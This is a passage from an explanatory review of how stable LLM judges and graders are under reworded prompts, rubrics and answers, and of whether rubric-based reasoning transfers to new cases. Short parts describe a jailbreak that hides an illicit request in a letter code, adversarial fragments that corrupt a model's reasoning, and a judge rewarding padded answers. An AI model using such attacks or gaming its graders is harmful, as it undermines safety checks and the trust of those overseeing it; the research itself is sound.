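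Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, but the loss was large enough to matter on only two, by the study's preset threshold. The loss was largest for rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5, at about three times the next largest. Coherence still did worst when its scale was collapsed to two values, so the number of possible scores doesn't fully explain the problem.

In an earlier version of the benchmark, one reworded factuality prompt reversed the meaning of "yes" and "no", which inflated the disagreement for every judge. Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew that version and rebuilt the test.

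### Explicit criteria or easier tasks

Some judgements in *Prompt Lottery* survived rewording much better than others.

| What the model judged | Average kappa | Lowest and highest model | Text to compare with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether evidence supports an answer | 0.69 | 0.55–0.90 | The evidence |
| Whether an answer is correct | 0.47 | 0.20–0.85 | The correct answer |
| Whether a reply has the same content as another | 0.39 | 0.23–0.54 | A reference reply |
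| Whether a reply is interesting | 0.39 | 0.15–0.55 | None |
| Whether a reply is specific | 0.39 | 0.23–0.55 | None |
| Whether a reply is understandable | 0.31 | 0.15–0.60 | None |
| General quality, from 1 to 10 | 0.28 | 0.20–0.42 | None |
| Whether a dialogue reply is good | 0.26 | 0.16–0.41 | None |

Subasic and colleagues suggest that concrete criteria make a judgement steadier, and their prompts give this some support. All five correctness prompts require the response to contain the information in the correct answer, including numbers and dates, and allow extra information. The five general-quality prompts use different criteria. One lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, another lists coherence and informativeness, and a third lists clarity and usefulness. These are five different short rubrics, so a judge that follows them closely should sometimes give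 different scores. People who compared pairs of prompts from the whole study gave them an average equivalence rating of 76 out of 100, which is high but leaves room for real differences.

The steadier tasks are also easier to judge. For example, whether a response contains the right date hardly depends on how someone words the question. A reference text may also help, but it isn't enough by itself, since the judges that compared a reply with a reference reply reached only 0.39.

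The summarization results don't fit well with the view that criteria explain the difference. The summarization prompts define coherence, consistency and fluency in some detail, yet when Subasic and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the newer GPT-5.1, kappa between the two models was only 0.25 on summaries, compared with 0.68 on dialogue and 0.82 on objective tasks. This is agreement between models rather than between wordings, but it suggests that a written definition doesn't make a vague quality easy to judge. Task difficulty probably explains a good part of the pattern, though these results don't show how much.

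Steadier scores did not guarantee steadier rankings either. Subasic and colleagues had the judge rank four models under each wording. Between wordings, 43.3% of the rank positions changed for the correctness of answers to reading questions, while none changed for general quality on one set of dialogues. The four models may have been nearly tied on correctness, in which case a few changed scores would be enough to reorder them.

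### Adding detail, then reasoning

A test that separates the effect of criteria from the effect of task difficulty must keep the task the same and change only how much the prompt explains. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026) did this in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, where seven models rated dialogue replies on five qualities, such as naturalness.

Item response theory comes from exam design. It estimates how able each pupil is and how hard each question is from the same set of answers. Here the texts take the place of the pupils, and the wordings of the prompt take the place of the questions. The chance that text j gets at least score k under wording p is:

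P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α_p (θ_j − β_pk)))

θ_j is the text's quality, which is the same for every wording. β_pk is the quality a text needs for an even chance of scoring k or more, and α_p is how sharply the wording separates better texts from worse ones. If a new wording makes the judge stricter, β rises and θ stays where it was.

For each wording, Choi and colleagues calculate how much the estimated quality varies among texts with the same score. They then divide the standard deviation of that figure across wordings by its mean. The result, C_V, is zero if the figure is the same for every wording, and they accept values below 0.1. C_V doesn't measure whether the scores themselves change. If one wording lowered every score by one point, C_V could still be zero, because the same texts would still be grouped together.

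The four wordings were the original prompt, a version with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with five synonyms. These changes are much smaller than those in *Prompt Lottery*. Choi and colleagues regard a prompt with rewritten sentences as a new instrument that needs its own test.

More detailed instructions reduced the variation for most models. Averaged over the five qualities, C_V fell from 0.23 to 0.12 for GPT-4o, from 0.21 to 0.12 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.25 to 0.16 for Llama 4 Maverick, but only from 0.29 to 0.28 for Llama 4 Scout. Choi and colleagues report a further improvement from adding chain-of-thought to the detailed instructions, but the averages of their results, shown here, are less clear.

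| Judge | Detailed instructions | Detailed instructions and chain-of-thought |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o | 0.12 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.16 | 0.06 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.28 | 0.24 |

Reasoning reduced the variation for four models and increased it for three, and the average over all seven rose slightly, from 0.16 to 0.17. Choi and colleagues highlight naturalness, on which GPT-4o did unusually well, with its C_V falling from 0.10 to 0.01. Each C_V is also calculated from only four wordings, so small differences could be noise. The experiment supports giving the judge more detail but not adding reasoning as a general remedy, though reasoning may be worth trying on a particular model.

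### Averaging over several wordings

A designer who can't find a stable wording can use several and combine the scores. Subasic and colleagues tried this on three datasets with public human ratings. The table gives the correlation between the judges' scores and the human ratings.

| Dataset | Original wording | Average of five wordings | Majority score, other cases dropped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upheld | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.63 |
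| Topical-Chat | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.62 |
| LLM-Arena | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Averaging raised the correlation by 0.05 to 0.12. The correlations in the last column are higher still, but they cover only the cases where more than half of the wordings produced the same score, which are likely to be the easy ones. When Subasic and colleagues included the remaining cases, using the average score for each, the correlations were 0.61, 0.51 and 0.52. These are higher than with plain averaging on one dataset and lower on the other two.

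The best single wording improved the correlation by at most 0.02, so the original wording wasn't an especially bad choice. Rewording changed individual scores a lot but barely affected the overall correlation. The gain must therefore come from combining scores rather than from finding a good prompt.

The gains may not come from the different wordings, though. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare their method with averaging repeated runs of one prompt. In Yamauchi and colleagues' experiment, averaging repeated runs raised GPT-4o's correlation by 0.063 when it had a reference answer but no criteria or reasoning. That increase is about the size of the smaller gains here.

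Using five wordings also requires five calls. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict when the first score would match the majority, which cut the average number of calls to about two and reproduced 86% of the decisions made with all five. Averaging does not remove an error that all the wordings share. If all five prompts lead the judge to give the silicon answer credit for core charge, the average will be 7 and will look reliable.

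### Rewording the rubric

Fewer experiments change only the wording of the criteria. Roy and colleagues include such a test in their audit of rubrics. Vaugrante and Hagendorff make a related change to the rating scale.

Hong and colleagues explicitly aim to reduce rubric instability, which they define as the share of scores expected to change when someone rewords or reorders the rubric. They have a model convert the rubric into a checklist once, then reuse that checklist unchanged for every text. The judge marks each item as absent, partly present or clearly present.

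Hong and colleagues compared this stored-checklist method with asking for one overall score, scoring each trait separately, extracting the relevant parts of a text before scoring it, and answering checklist questions. Using two GPT-4o models and two Llama 3.1 models as judges, they report that scores from the stored checklist were more stable across equivalent wordings of the rubric. However, the method also adjusts scores to human grades, which may offset some of the changes caused by rewording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checklist. Storing the checklist also can't help a teacher who rewords the rubric and generates a new checklist, unless the two checklists are much the same.

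A stable score is weak evidence that the judge applied the rubric, because a judge that ignored the criteria would also do very well in a rewording test. The small judge that Bagaria and colleagues tested may have ignored them.

### Rewording the answer

In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) altered answers from SciEntsBank, a collection of students' short answers to school science questions, and had Qwen 2.5 72B grade them against a reference answer. Paraphrasing barely changed grading accuracy. Typos and simulated scanning errors lowered it somewhat, and replacing words with synonyms lowered it most.

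Swapping a few words did more harm than rewriting the sentence, and the examples suggest this is because the software chose poor synonyms. One student correctly wrote that "the motor will go on", and the software changed this to "The alarm will go off", which Qwen was right to reject. In another case, the substitutions produced nonsense about "none others them same materials", and Qwen then faulted the student for naming quartz, a word that appeared nowhere in the answer. The test caused the first failure, and Qwen was at least partly responsible for the second. Deng and colleagues don't report how common each kind was.

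Their largest drop in accuracy came from adding more grades, not from rewording. Accuracy was 76% when Qwen chose between correct and incorrect, and 57% when it chose among five grades, including "partially correct" and "contradictory". A guess is less likely to be right with five options than with two, but kappa, which corrects for chance, also fell from 0.51 to 0.34. The prompt named the five grades without describing them, so the drop shows that fine distinctions are difficult, not that detailed rubrics reduce accuracy.

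*Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) tested four judges, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on several kinds of change. FORTRESS and HarmBench contain responses to dangerous requests, and PERSUADE contains student essays scored from 1 to 6. The table gives the percentage of scores that matched the expected score, averaged over the judges.

| Change to the text | FORTRESS | HarmBench | PERSUADE |
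|---|---|---|---|
| None, judged again | 83.3 | 68.2 | 37.5 |
| Paraphrase | 57.5 | 71.7 | 60.0 |
| Spacing and indentation (average of three tests) | 78.3 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| Rewritten to deserve the opposite verdict | 50.0 | 63.3 | Not tested |

Dev and colleagues conclude that layout is a bigger problem than paraphrase. This is true for two of the three collections, but on FORTRESS paraphrasing did much more damage than layout changes. The essay results are hard to interpret because judges gave the expected score more often to paraphrased essays than to unchanged essays in repeated runs, and paraphrasing is very unlikely to have made the judges more reliable. Most tests used about ten texts, so a single score can change a judge's result by ten percentage points.

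Essays are also poorly suited to testing the effect of paraphrase. GPT-4o mini wrote the new versions and may well have improved the schoolchildren's grammar and flow. If the rubric rewards good writing, a higher score is then correct. Paraphrasing the silicon answer would be a fairer test because its rubric has no criterion for style.

The rewrites that should have reversed the verdict, shown in the last row, matter as much as the paraphrases. On FORTRESS, the judges caught only half of them, and *A Judge Should Know What Changed* found a similar weakness.

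### Padding an answer

Sharma, Kenstler and Liu, in *RubricRobustness* (2026), also changed the answers and kept the grader and the wording of its rubric fixed. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted sentences at random or added irrelevant ones, and graded the results with HealthBench and WildBench, a set of general user requests.

All these changes should lower the score, so this is a test of sensitivity rather than stability. The score fell sharply as the share of reversed sentences grew, with a slope of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant sentences lowered it much less. It often took changes to more than 35% of the sentences to lower the score by a quarter.

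A judge that gives a padded answer full marks may be applying the rubric correctly. If every criterion only requires the answer to contain something, adding off-topic text doesn't lower the score. A student could add a paragraph about the history of silicon and keep all 5 points, since the rubric has no penalty for it. Sharma and colleagues therefore present their method as a way to check what a rubric covers. A free-form grader might detect the padding, though the small judges in Tapwal and colleagues' tests tended to reward it.

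### When the explanation changes and the answer holds

A model's explanation can change even when its verdict stays the same. In *Robust Answers, Fragile Logic*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) looked for small changes to a question that spoil a model's free-form reasoning without changing its answer. Their method, MATCHA, inserts word fragments equal to about a fifth of the question's length, then replaces some of them with fragments chosen to disturb the reasoning as much as possible and the answer as little as possible. Another model checks that the question still means roughly the same.

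In one example, three children have 9, 5 and 2 balloons. With the fragment "amps-bal" in the question, a small DeepSeek-R1 model still answered 16, but in its reasoning it counted the fragment as a fourth child with 2 balloons and got 18.

Across five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the answer stayed correct while the reasoning went wrong in 4% to 14% of the questions the model had first answered correctly. In another 30% to 50%, the answer became wrong. Searching for damaging fragments added little on the GSM8K math problems. With Llama 3 8B, the search succeeded 14.7% of the time, compared with 10.0% for random fragments.

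Jiang and colleagues had the models answer first and explain afterwards, as Deng and colleagues' grading prompt does. The result is therefore a warning about justifications written after a verdict, not about chain-of-thought. The inserted fragments also aren't paraphrases, and few students would write "amps-bal".

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares rubric-guided and free-form reasoning on the same cases with the same rewordings. Choi and colleagues come closest for reworded instructions, but they added reasoning only to prompts that were already detailed. Hong and colleagues compared several ways of applying a rubric but did not include free-form reasoning.

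A rubric could make grades more or less stable when the wording changes. Choi and colleagues found that detailed instructions made most of their judges steadier, and Bellibatlu and colleagues found ratings from 1 to 5 less stable than choices between two options. Both findings favour a rubric that asks for a true or false on each criterion. But a rubric also requires more verdicts, and any of them could change. If rewording flipped each of the four silicon marks 5% of the time, independently, at least one mark would change in 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%, of cases, and the total would change in nearly all of those. A free-form grader that gives one overall score might change its score more or less often than that.

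A direct test would give one model the same rubric in both prompts and let it reason freely in one and criterion by criterion in the other. It would reword the instructions, the rubric and the answers separately, repeat every prompt unchanged, and subtract the changes that occur anyway:

effect of the rubric-guided steps = (changes after rewording − changes on repeats) with guided reasoning − the same difference with free reasoning

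A negative result would mean the guided steps made the judge steadier. The test would also need to include answers with a required fact removed, to catch a judge that never changes its score.

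## Tests on new kinds of case, with prompted and trained models

Rewording a case doesn't change its substance, but a grader in regular use soon has to judge cases that differ in substance from the ones its designer tested it on. Three kinds of change matter for a rubric.

| What changes | Example | What the grader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| The cases, under the same criteria | A student explains the silicon energies in half-finished sentences and skips steps | Recognise a familiar point, or its absence, in unfamiliar work |
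| The criteria | A new chemistry question arrives with its own rubric | Apply a rule it has only just read |
| The domain | The grader moves from chemistry answers to insurance claims | Apply rules in a field with different facts and conventions |

A prompt has no training distribution of its own, but the model does, so a case can resemble one model's training data and not another's, even when both models are given the same prompt. Something like overfitting can still happen with prompts. A designer who keeps changing the instructions until they work on 20 sample answers may end up with a prompt that works better on those 20 than on the next 200.

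### Students' solutions and model-written ones

Researchers often test judges on solutions written by other models. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked whether the results carry over to real students' work. They collected 224 answers from high-school exams, 16 for each of 14 problems on topics such as trigonometry and sequences. They then had a range of mostly small models write 224 student-style solutions to the same problems. Experts graded both sets by the same process.

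Each judge received the problem, the solution and a reference answer with a step-by-step rubric, and had to analyse the solution against the rubric before scoring it. The table shows what percentage of the judges' scores matched the experts' exactly and what percentage were off by two points or more.

| Judge | Exact match, model-written | Exact match, students | Off by 2+, model-written | Off by 2+, students |
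|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.6 | 37.7 | 12.8 | 28.7 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 57.8 | 37.9 | 17.4 | 26.3 |
| GPT-5.2 | 51.6 | 33.9 | 26.9 | 41.1 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37.4 | 25.9 | 43.4 | 48.7 |

All four judges did worse on the students' work, although the two sets had similar shares of weak and strong solutions. DeepSeek did poorly on both sets, and the difference in its large errors is small enough to be due to chance.

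Ambiguity in the rubric doesn't explain the low scores. A second expert regraded 50 student answers without seeing the original marks. The two experts agreed exactly on 41 and never differed by two points or more. A sample of 50 could miss a few large disagreements, but not enough to bring the experts' rate close to the judges' 26% to 49%.

Mao and colleagues sorted the 64 student answers on which Gemini was off by at least two points:

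- **Error severity (26 cases):** Gemini and the experts disagreed about how much a mistake should cost, often because Gemini gave credit for later work that depended on it.
- **Logical rigour (20 cases):** Gemini was too lenient about a gap in the argument, such as a condition the student never proved.
- **Process norms (18 cases):** the student skipped steps or set out the work in an unusual way.
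- **Insight recognition (no cases):** the student used a valid method that the rubric didn't list.

The empty category is surprising, because a reference solution could lead a grader to mark down valid but unusual methods. Gemini's large errors had other causes, and in all four examples that Mao and colleagues print, it gave too much credit.

In one case, a student simplifying a trigonometric function replaced 2 sin *x* cos *x* with 2 sin 2*x*, when it equals sin 2*x*. Gemini called this a major error but still gave 11 points out of 14, because the later steps made sense for the wrong function, while the experts gave 2. In another case, the student stated the sides of a triangle without solving for them. Gemini treated the words "By the Law of Cosines" as implying the missing algebra and gave full marks, while the experts gave 9 out of 14.

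Gemini described the trigonometry mistake accurately but deducted the wrong number of points for it. A reviewer who checked only whether Gemini had found the mistake would have missed the bad grade. Many exam boards award points for sound work that follows a mistake, so a rubric needs to state whether it allows this.

Changing the prompt didn't close the gap. Adding a verification phase raised Gemini's share of large errors from 28.7% to 34.8%. An instruction to continue unclear reasoning in the student's own direction raised it to 33.9%, perhaps because it encouraged grading that was already too generous. Gemini and Qwen remained below 40% exact agreement even when given two graded examples from the same problem.

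Presentation doesn't seem to be the main problem either. Mao and colleagues took 72 answers that Gemini had graded badly and rewrote them in a standard format, but Gemini then came within two points of the correct grade on only eight. Because they chose only answers Gemini had already got wrong, regrading the originals might have corrected some of those eight too.

The researchers suspect that the judges struggle because students reason in ways that are hard for models to predict. To measure this, they gave Qwen3-8B each flawed passage and recorded the highest probability it assigned to any token in the next step. The average was 0.11 for students and 0.33 for model-written solutions. This shows that the two kinds of reasoning differ, but not that the difference caused the grading errors. A firmer test would compare the judges' errors on more and less predictable student answers. The students'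 work also went through handwriting recognition, and any transcription errors the researchers missed would affect only the student set.

Every judge in the experiment had the rubric, so the results can't show whether a rubric helps. They do show that it doesn't guarantee good grading of unfamiliar work. If judges without a rubric lost even more accuracy on the students' answers, the rubric would be helping somewhat.

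### New questions with new rubrics

A prompted judge can grade answers to a new question as soon as someone writes a rubric for it, but a model trained on graded answers may have learned to grade only the kinds of question it was trained on. Suppose a school trains a grader on 1,000 answers to a question about silicon, with the same rubric attached to each. Because the rubric never changes, the model can ignore it and learn that answers mentioning an inner shell earn high marks. It would then do well on the next 200 answers about silicon and badly on a question about boiling points.

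To detect this, researchers have to hold out whole questions, rather than some of the answers to each, and include a second grader that never sees a rubric. If both graders do equally well on the new questions, the transfer comes from a general sense of what a good answer looks like, and the rubric adds nothing. Researchers could also check the first grader by altering the new question's rubric.

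### Whether free-form reasoning transfers

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* that free-form reasoning doesn't handle new cases well, because a model writes steps that resemble those in its training data, and the steps become unreliable as problems differ more from that data. If they are right, rubrics may help on new cases.

They tested this by training models from scratch on letter puzzles, which gave them full control over what the models had seen. One operation moves every letter 13 places along the alphabet, so APPLE becomes NCCYR. The other moves the first letter to the end, so APPLE becomes PPLEA. A typical puzzle applies two operations in a row, and the model writes the intermediate result before the answer.

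The model was always right on combinations it had trained on. When it was trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, it was right 0.01% of the time. It wrote the intermediate result correctly every time and then gave the wrong answer. The choice of training data may explain this. If the missing combination was two position shifts, for example, every position shift in training came with a letter shift, so the model could learn to apply the two together instead of using the second instruction.

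Models trained on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, often because they added or removed letters to get back to four. A tiny amount of training on the new combinations, about 0.015% of the data, fixed most of the failures on them.

Zhao and colleagues support the argument with a bound on the error:

test error ≤ training error + 2*B*Δ + *B*√(log(1/δ) / 2*n*)

*B* is the largest possible loss on one problem, *n* is the number of training examples, and the bound is meant to hold with probability 1 − δ. Δ measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems. It ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

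The bound gives less support than it appears to, so the case rests on the experiments. The bound limits how large the error can be but doesn't predict that it will be large, and once Δ passes 0.5 it rules nothing out. It applies equally to direct answering, because it doesn't involve written reasoning. It also holds only for a model chosen independently of the training examples, since a model that had memorised them would have no training error but could still fail on new problems of the same kind.

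Goedecke objects in *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?* that those experiments don't involve reasoning. Shifting letters means following a fixed procedure, whereas a reasoning model weighs options in ordinary language and switches to another when one fails. He also objects that a model of about 600,000 parameters is too small to support general conclusions, and that the paper never compares models with people, who also do badly outside their own field.

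The objection about size is weaker now, because the current version of the paper reports similar trends in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 14B after fine-tuning on the puzzles. The objection about language still stands, because the tasks are still letter puzzles. The comparison with people matters for whether "mirage" is the right word, but it matters less to someone choosing a grader. An examiner needs to know whether the model can grade the exam, and on the problems in *RealMath-Eval*, people graded much more reliably than models did.

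### Familiar steps in new combinations

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026) report a more favourable result with similar puzzles in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*. They trained Qwen3-4B on five operations, such as reversing a string or removing duplicates, and tested it on longer sequences of operations than it was trained on. The table gives accuracy in percent.

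| Training examples | 3 steps, written out | 9 steps, written out | 3 steps, answer only | 9 steps, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single operations | 91.8 | 22.3 | 10.9 | 0.7 |
| Sequences of three | 99.3 | 79.3 | 75.9 | 5.1 |
| Sequences of three and five | 100.0 | 90.4 | 51.0 | 5.7 |

A model trained only on single operations could chain three of them if it wrote out each result, but mostly failed if it didn't. Liang and colleagues explain this by treating a long problem as a series of short ones. Under their bound, the error on the whole problem is at most a fixed multiple of the sum of the errors on the steps, so a model that is good at every step can solve a new combination.

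The model's accuracy of 91.8% over three steps works out at about 97% per step, which would give 77% over nine steps if each step stayed equally easy. Its actual accuracy over nine steps was 22.3%. The same steps were evidently harder for the model in a long problem than in a short one, perhaps because it had never seen a long list of pending operations. Practice on sequences of three removed most of that difficulty.

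Restating the remaining operations and the current string at each step also helped the model. Without this, average accuracy on seven-step problems fell from 85.4% to 67.6%. A rubric-guided prompt does something similar when it makes the model restate a criterion before judging it.

In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026), a small model trained with reinforcement learning on problems needing at most four steps generalized to unseen, more complex problems. These findings are compatible with those of Zhao and colleagues, because Zhao's models had very little variety to learn from. Together, the findings suggest that a model applying a rubric should find a new combination of familiar judgements easier than a criterion of an unfamiliar kind. This is an inference, because the models in the three studies were not asked to read and apply written criteria.

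### From reading a policy to remembering it

A company that wants its model to follow a policy in every conversation can put the policy in every prompt, or it can train the model to reason from it. The best-known early example of training is OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which covers the company's o-series reasoning models. Earlier safety training used written policies only to label good and bad answers, so the model had to infer the rules from examples. Deliberative alignment teaches the model the text of the policy, in four stages:

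1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. It adds the relevant policy to a set of prompts, collects reasoning and answers that refer to the policy, and then deletes the policy from the prompts.
3. It fine-tunes the model on these examples, so the model learns to recall the policy and reason from it without seeing it.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, using a reward model that can read the policy.

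In one example of the kind of shift this is meant to handle, a user asks o1 how to take payments for a website without the police being able to trace them. The user writes the request in a simple letter code and tells the model not to print the decoded text. The request looks unusual, but o1 has been trained on the relevant policy, which covers helping people break the law. In its reasoning, o1 decodes the message, compares it with that policy, and refuses.

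In OpenAI's tests, o1 was better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro at resisting attempts to get around its safety rules, and it refused fewer harmless requests. OpenAI also reports strong generalization to unfamiliar safety scenarios, but gives no figures for it in the announcement.

The comparison can't show how much the policy text contributed. The o1 model differs from the other three in its general reasoning ability and much of its training, and either could help it recognize a disguised request. A fairer comparison would use the same model trained on the same requests, with reasoning but without the policy.

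Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Deliberative Alignment*, adds that people had essentially designed the attacks in these tests against models without this training. Attackers who target the reasoning itself may do better. He also argues that reasoning from rules helps only as far as the rules are right. The chatbot with the 60-day return policy had the same problem on a smaller scale.

Shan and Shao group deliberative alignment with methods that apply one fixed set of principles everywhere, and point out that these methods assume the principles transfer to every input. Methods that use new criteria for each case avoid that assumption, but they depend on the model that writes the criteria and the model that checks them.

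### Guidelines or more training

*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (ICML 2025) offers one reason why reasoning from criteria might transfer better than learning from examples. It examined models trained simply to refuse harmful requests. These models often fail against new kinds of attack, but safety improved a lot when the researchers drew several responses to the same attack and kept the best. The models could evidently produce a safe response but didn't do so consistently.

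The researchers then trained models to reason from written guidelines that approach safety from several perspectives, and the models resisted unfamiliar attacks better. Because this method adds both guidelines and reasoning, comparing it with plain refusal training doesn't by itself show which addition helped.

Training can also transfer, or fail to transfer, for reasons that have little to do with criteria. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compares models given extra training on "aligned" or "misaligned" documents. The choice of documents mattered in tests close to the training data. In ordinary chat, however, both versions ended up similarly well aligned, and when acting as agents, neither differed from a model without the extra training. Yet a separate OpenAI study found that training beneficial behaviour in a single domain improved alignment in unrelated ones.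 A good result in a new domain is therefore weak evidence that written criteria caused it.

### Policies supplied at run time

A model trained by deliberative alignment stores its policy in its parameters, so changing the policy requires more training. Some content-moderation models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard (October 2025), avoid this by taking the policy as input with each post. A forum can then apply new rules the day it writes them, provided the model follows the text it is given.

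Ordinary accuracy doesn't show that a model is following the policy it was given, because most policies forbid much the same things. A model could ignore the policy, apply a typical one it learned in training, and still be right most of the time. The informative cases are those where the supplied policy differs from the typical one. Suppose a user offers a kitchen knife for sale. One forum bans the sale of anything with a blade and another bans only firearms, so the model should remove the post from the first and leave it up on the second.

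The same test can separate the effect of the policy from the effect of the training. Researchers would give the same posts to an ordinary model and the specially trained one, with and without the policy. If the ordinary model does better with the policy, that gain comes from the policy's criteria. If the trained model does better than the ordinary one when both read a policy that is new to them, that further gain comes from the training. Comparing a policy-reading model with another company's classifier shows which product works better, but not how much the policy and the training each contribute.

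### Writing a rubric before answering

Yu, Xu and colleagues (*Think-with-Rubrics*, 2026) come closer to this kind of separation, although their task is following instructions rather than making structured decisions. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base to write a rubric of about ten criteria for each request, and then an answer that meets it. Other versions of the model reasoned freely before answering or answered directly.

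All versions first learned their format from examples and then went through reinforcement learning. Another 8-billion-parameter model judged how well each answer met a rubric, and the reward depended on that judgment. The free-reasoning and direct versions were always judged on a rubric supplied with the training data. The versions that wrote rubrics were judged on the supplied rubric, their own, or both. The table gives scores on three tests of instruction following.

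| Written before the answer | Rubric used for the reward | IFEval | IFBench | InfoBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Supplied | 59.0 | 20.4 | 82.4 | 53.9 |
| Free reasoning | Supplied | 59.7 | 22.1 | 80.2 | 54.0 |
| Own rubric | Supplied | 64.9 | 23.1 | 82.4 | 56.8 |
| Own rubric | Own | 64.7 | 25.9 | 81.0 | 57.2 |
| Own rubric | Both | 65.6 | 24.8 | 83.2 | 57.9 |

Yu and colleagues report a gain of 3.87 points over free reasoning (the last row compared with the second). About 2.8 of those points come from having the model write a rubric instead of reasoning freely, with the supplied rubric determining the reward in both cases. The other 1.1 come from also rewarding the model for meeting its own rubric, which is a change in training. Free reasoning gained almost nothing over direct answering. The rubrics were also shorter than the free reasoning, averaging 231 tokens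 compared with 401.

Most of the 2.8 points come from IFEval. On IFBench, a harder test of how well instruction following generalizes, writing a rubric gained only one point when the supplied rubric was the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the free-reasoning model scored 24.8 on IFBench, matching the version in the last row. Reinforcement learning then lowered its score to 22.1. Writing a rubric may have partly protected the model from damage by the later training.

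For the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base, by contrast, nearly all the gain came from changing the reward. When the reward was based on the supplied rubric, having the model write its own rubric raised its average score on IFEval and IFBench from 39.1 to 39.6. Rewarding the model for meeting its own rubric instead raised the average to 43.2.

The larger model did not follow its own criteria reliably at first either. After the initial training on examples, its answers earned about 60% of the available credit under the rubrics it had just written. Reinforcement learning raised this to 72% with the supplied rubric as the reward, and to 74% when the model was also rewarded for consistency with its own rubric, so the second reward added little. Somov and colleagues' preference training on edited checklists also improved consistency unevenly.

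The gains were larger on some open-ended tasks, which are further from explicit instructions. On EvalAgent, which checks answers against criteria that experts consider important, the free-reasoning model met 40.0% of the criteria. The model that wrote rubrics met 47.8% with the same reward and 50.1% with both rewards. Some of this gain probably comes from covering more points, because the score fell from 50.1% to 45.6% when the training no longer rewarded the model for writing rubrics of about ten criteria. The rubrics matched at most 44% of the experts' criteria.

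Yu and colleagues also gave the rubrics to a separate judge, which used them to pick the better answers on RewardBench 2, a test for judges. This comes closest to testing whether criteria written for producing answers also work for grading them. The judge was right 71.3% of the time with rubrics from the untrained model, 74.6% with rubrics from the model trained on supplied rubrics, and 68.1% with rubrics from the model trained only to satisfy its own. That last model was one of the best at following instructions, but it had learned to write criteria that helped it produce its own answers and were poor for grading others.
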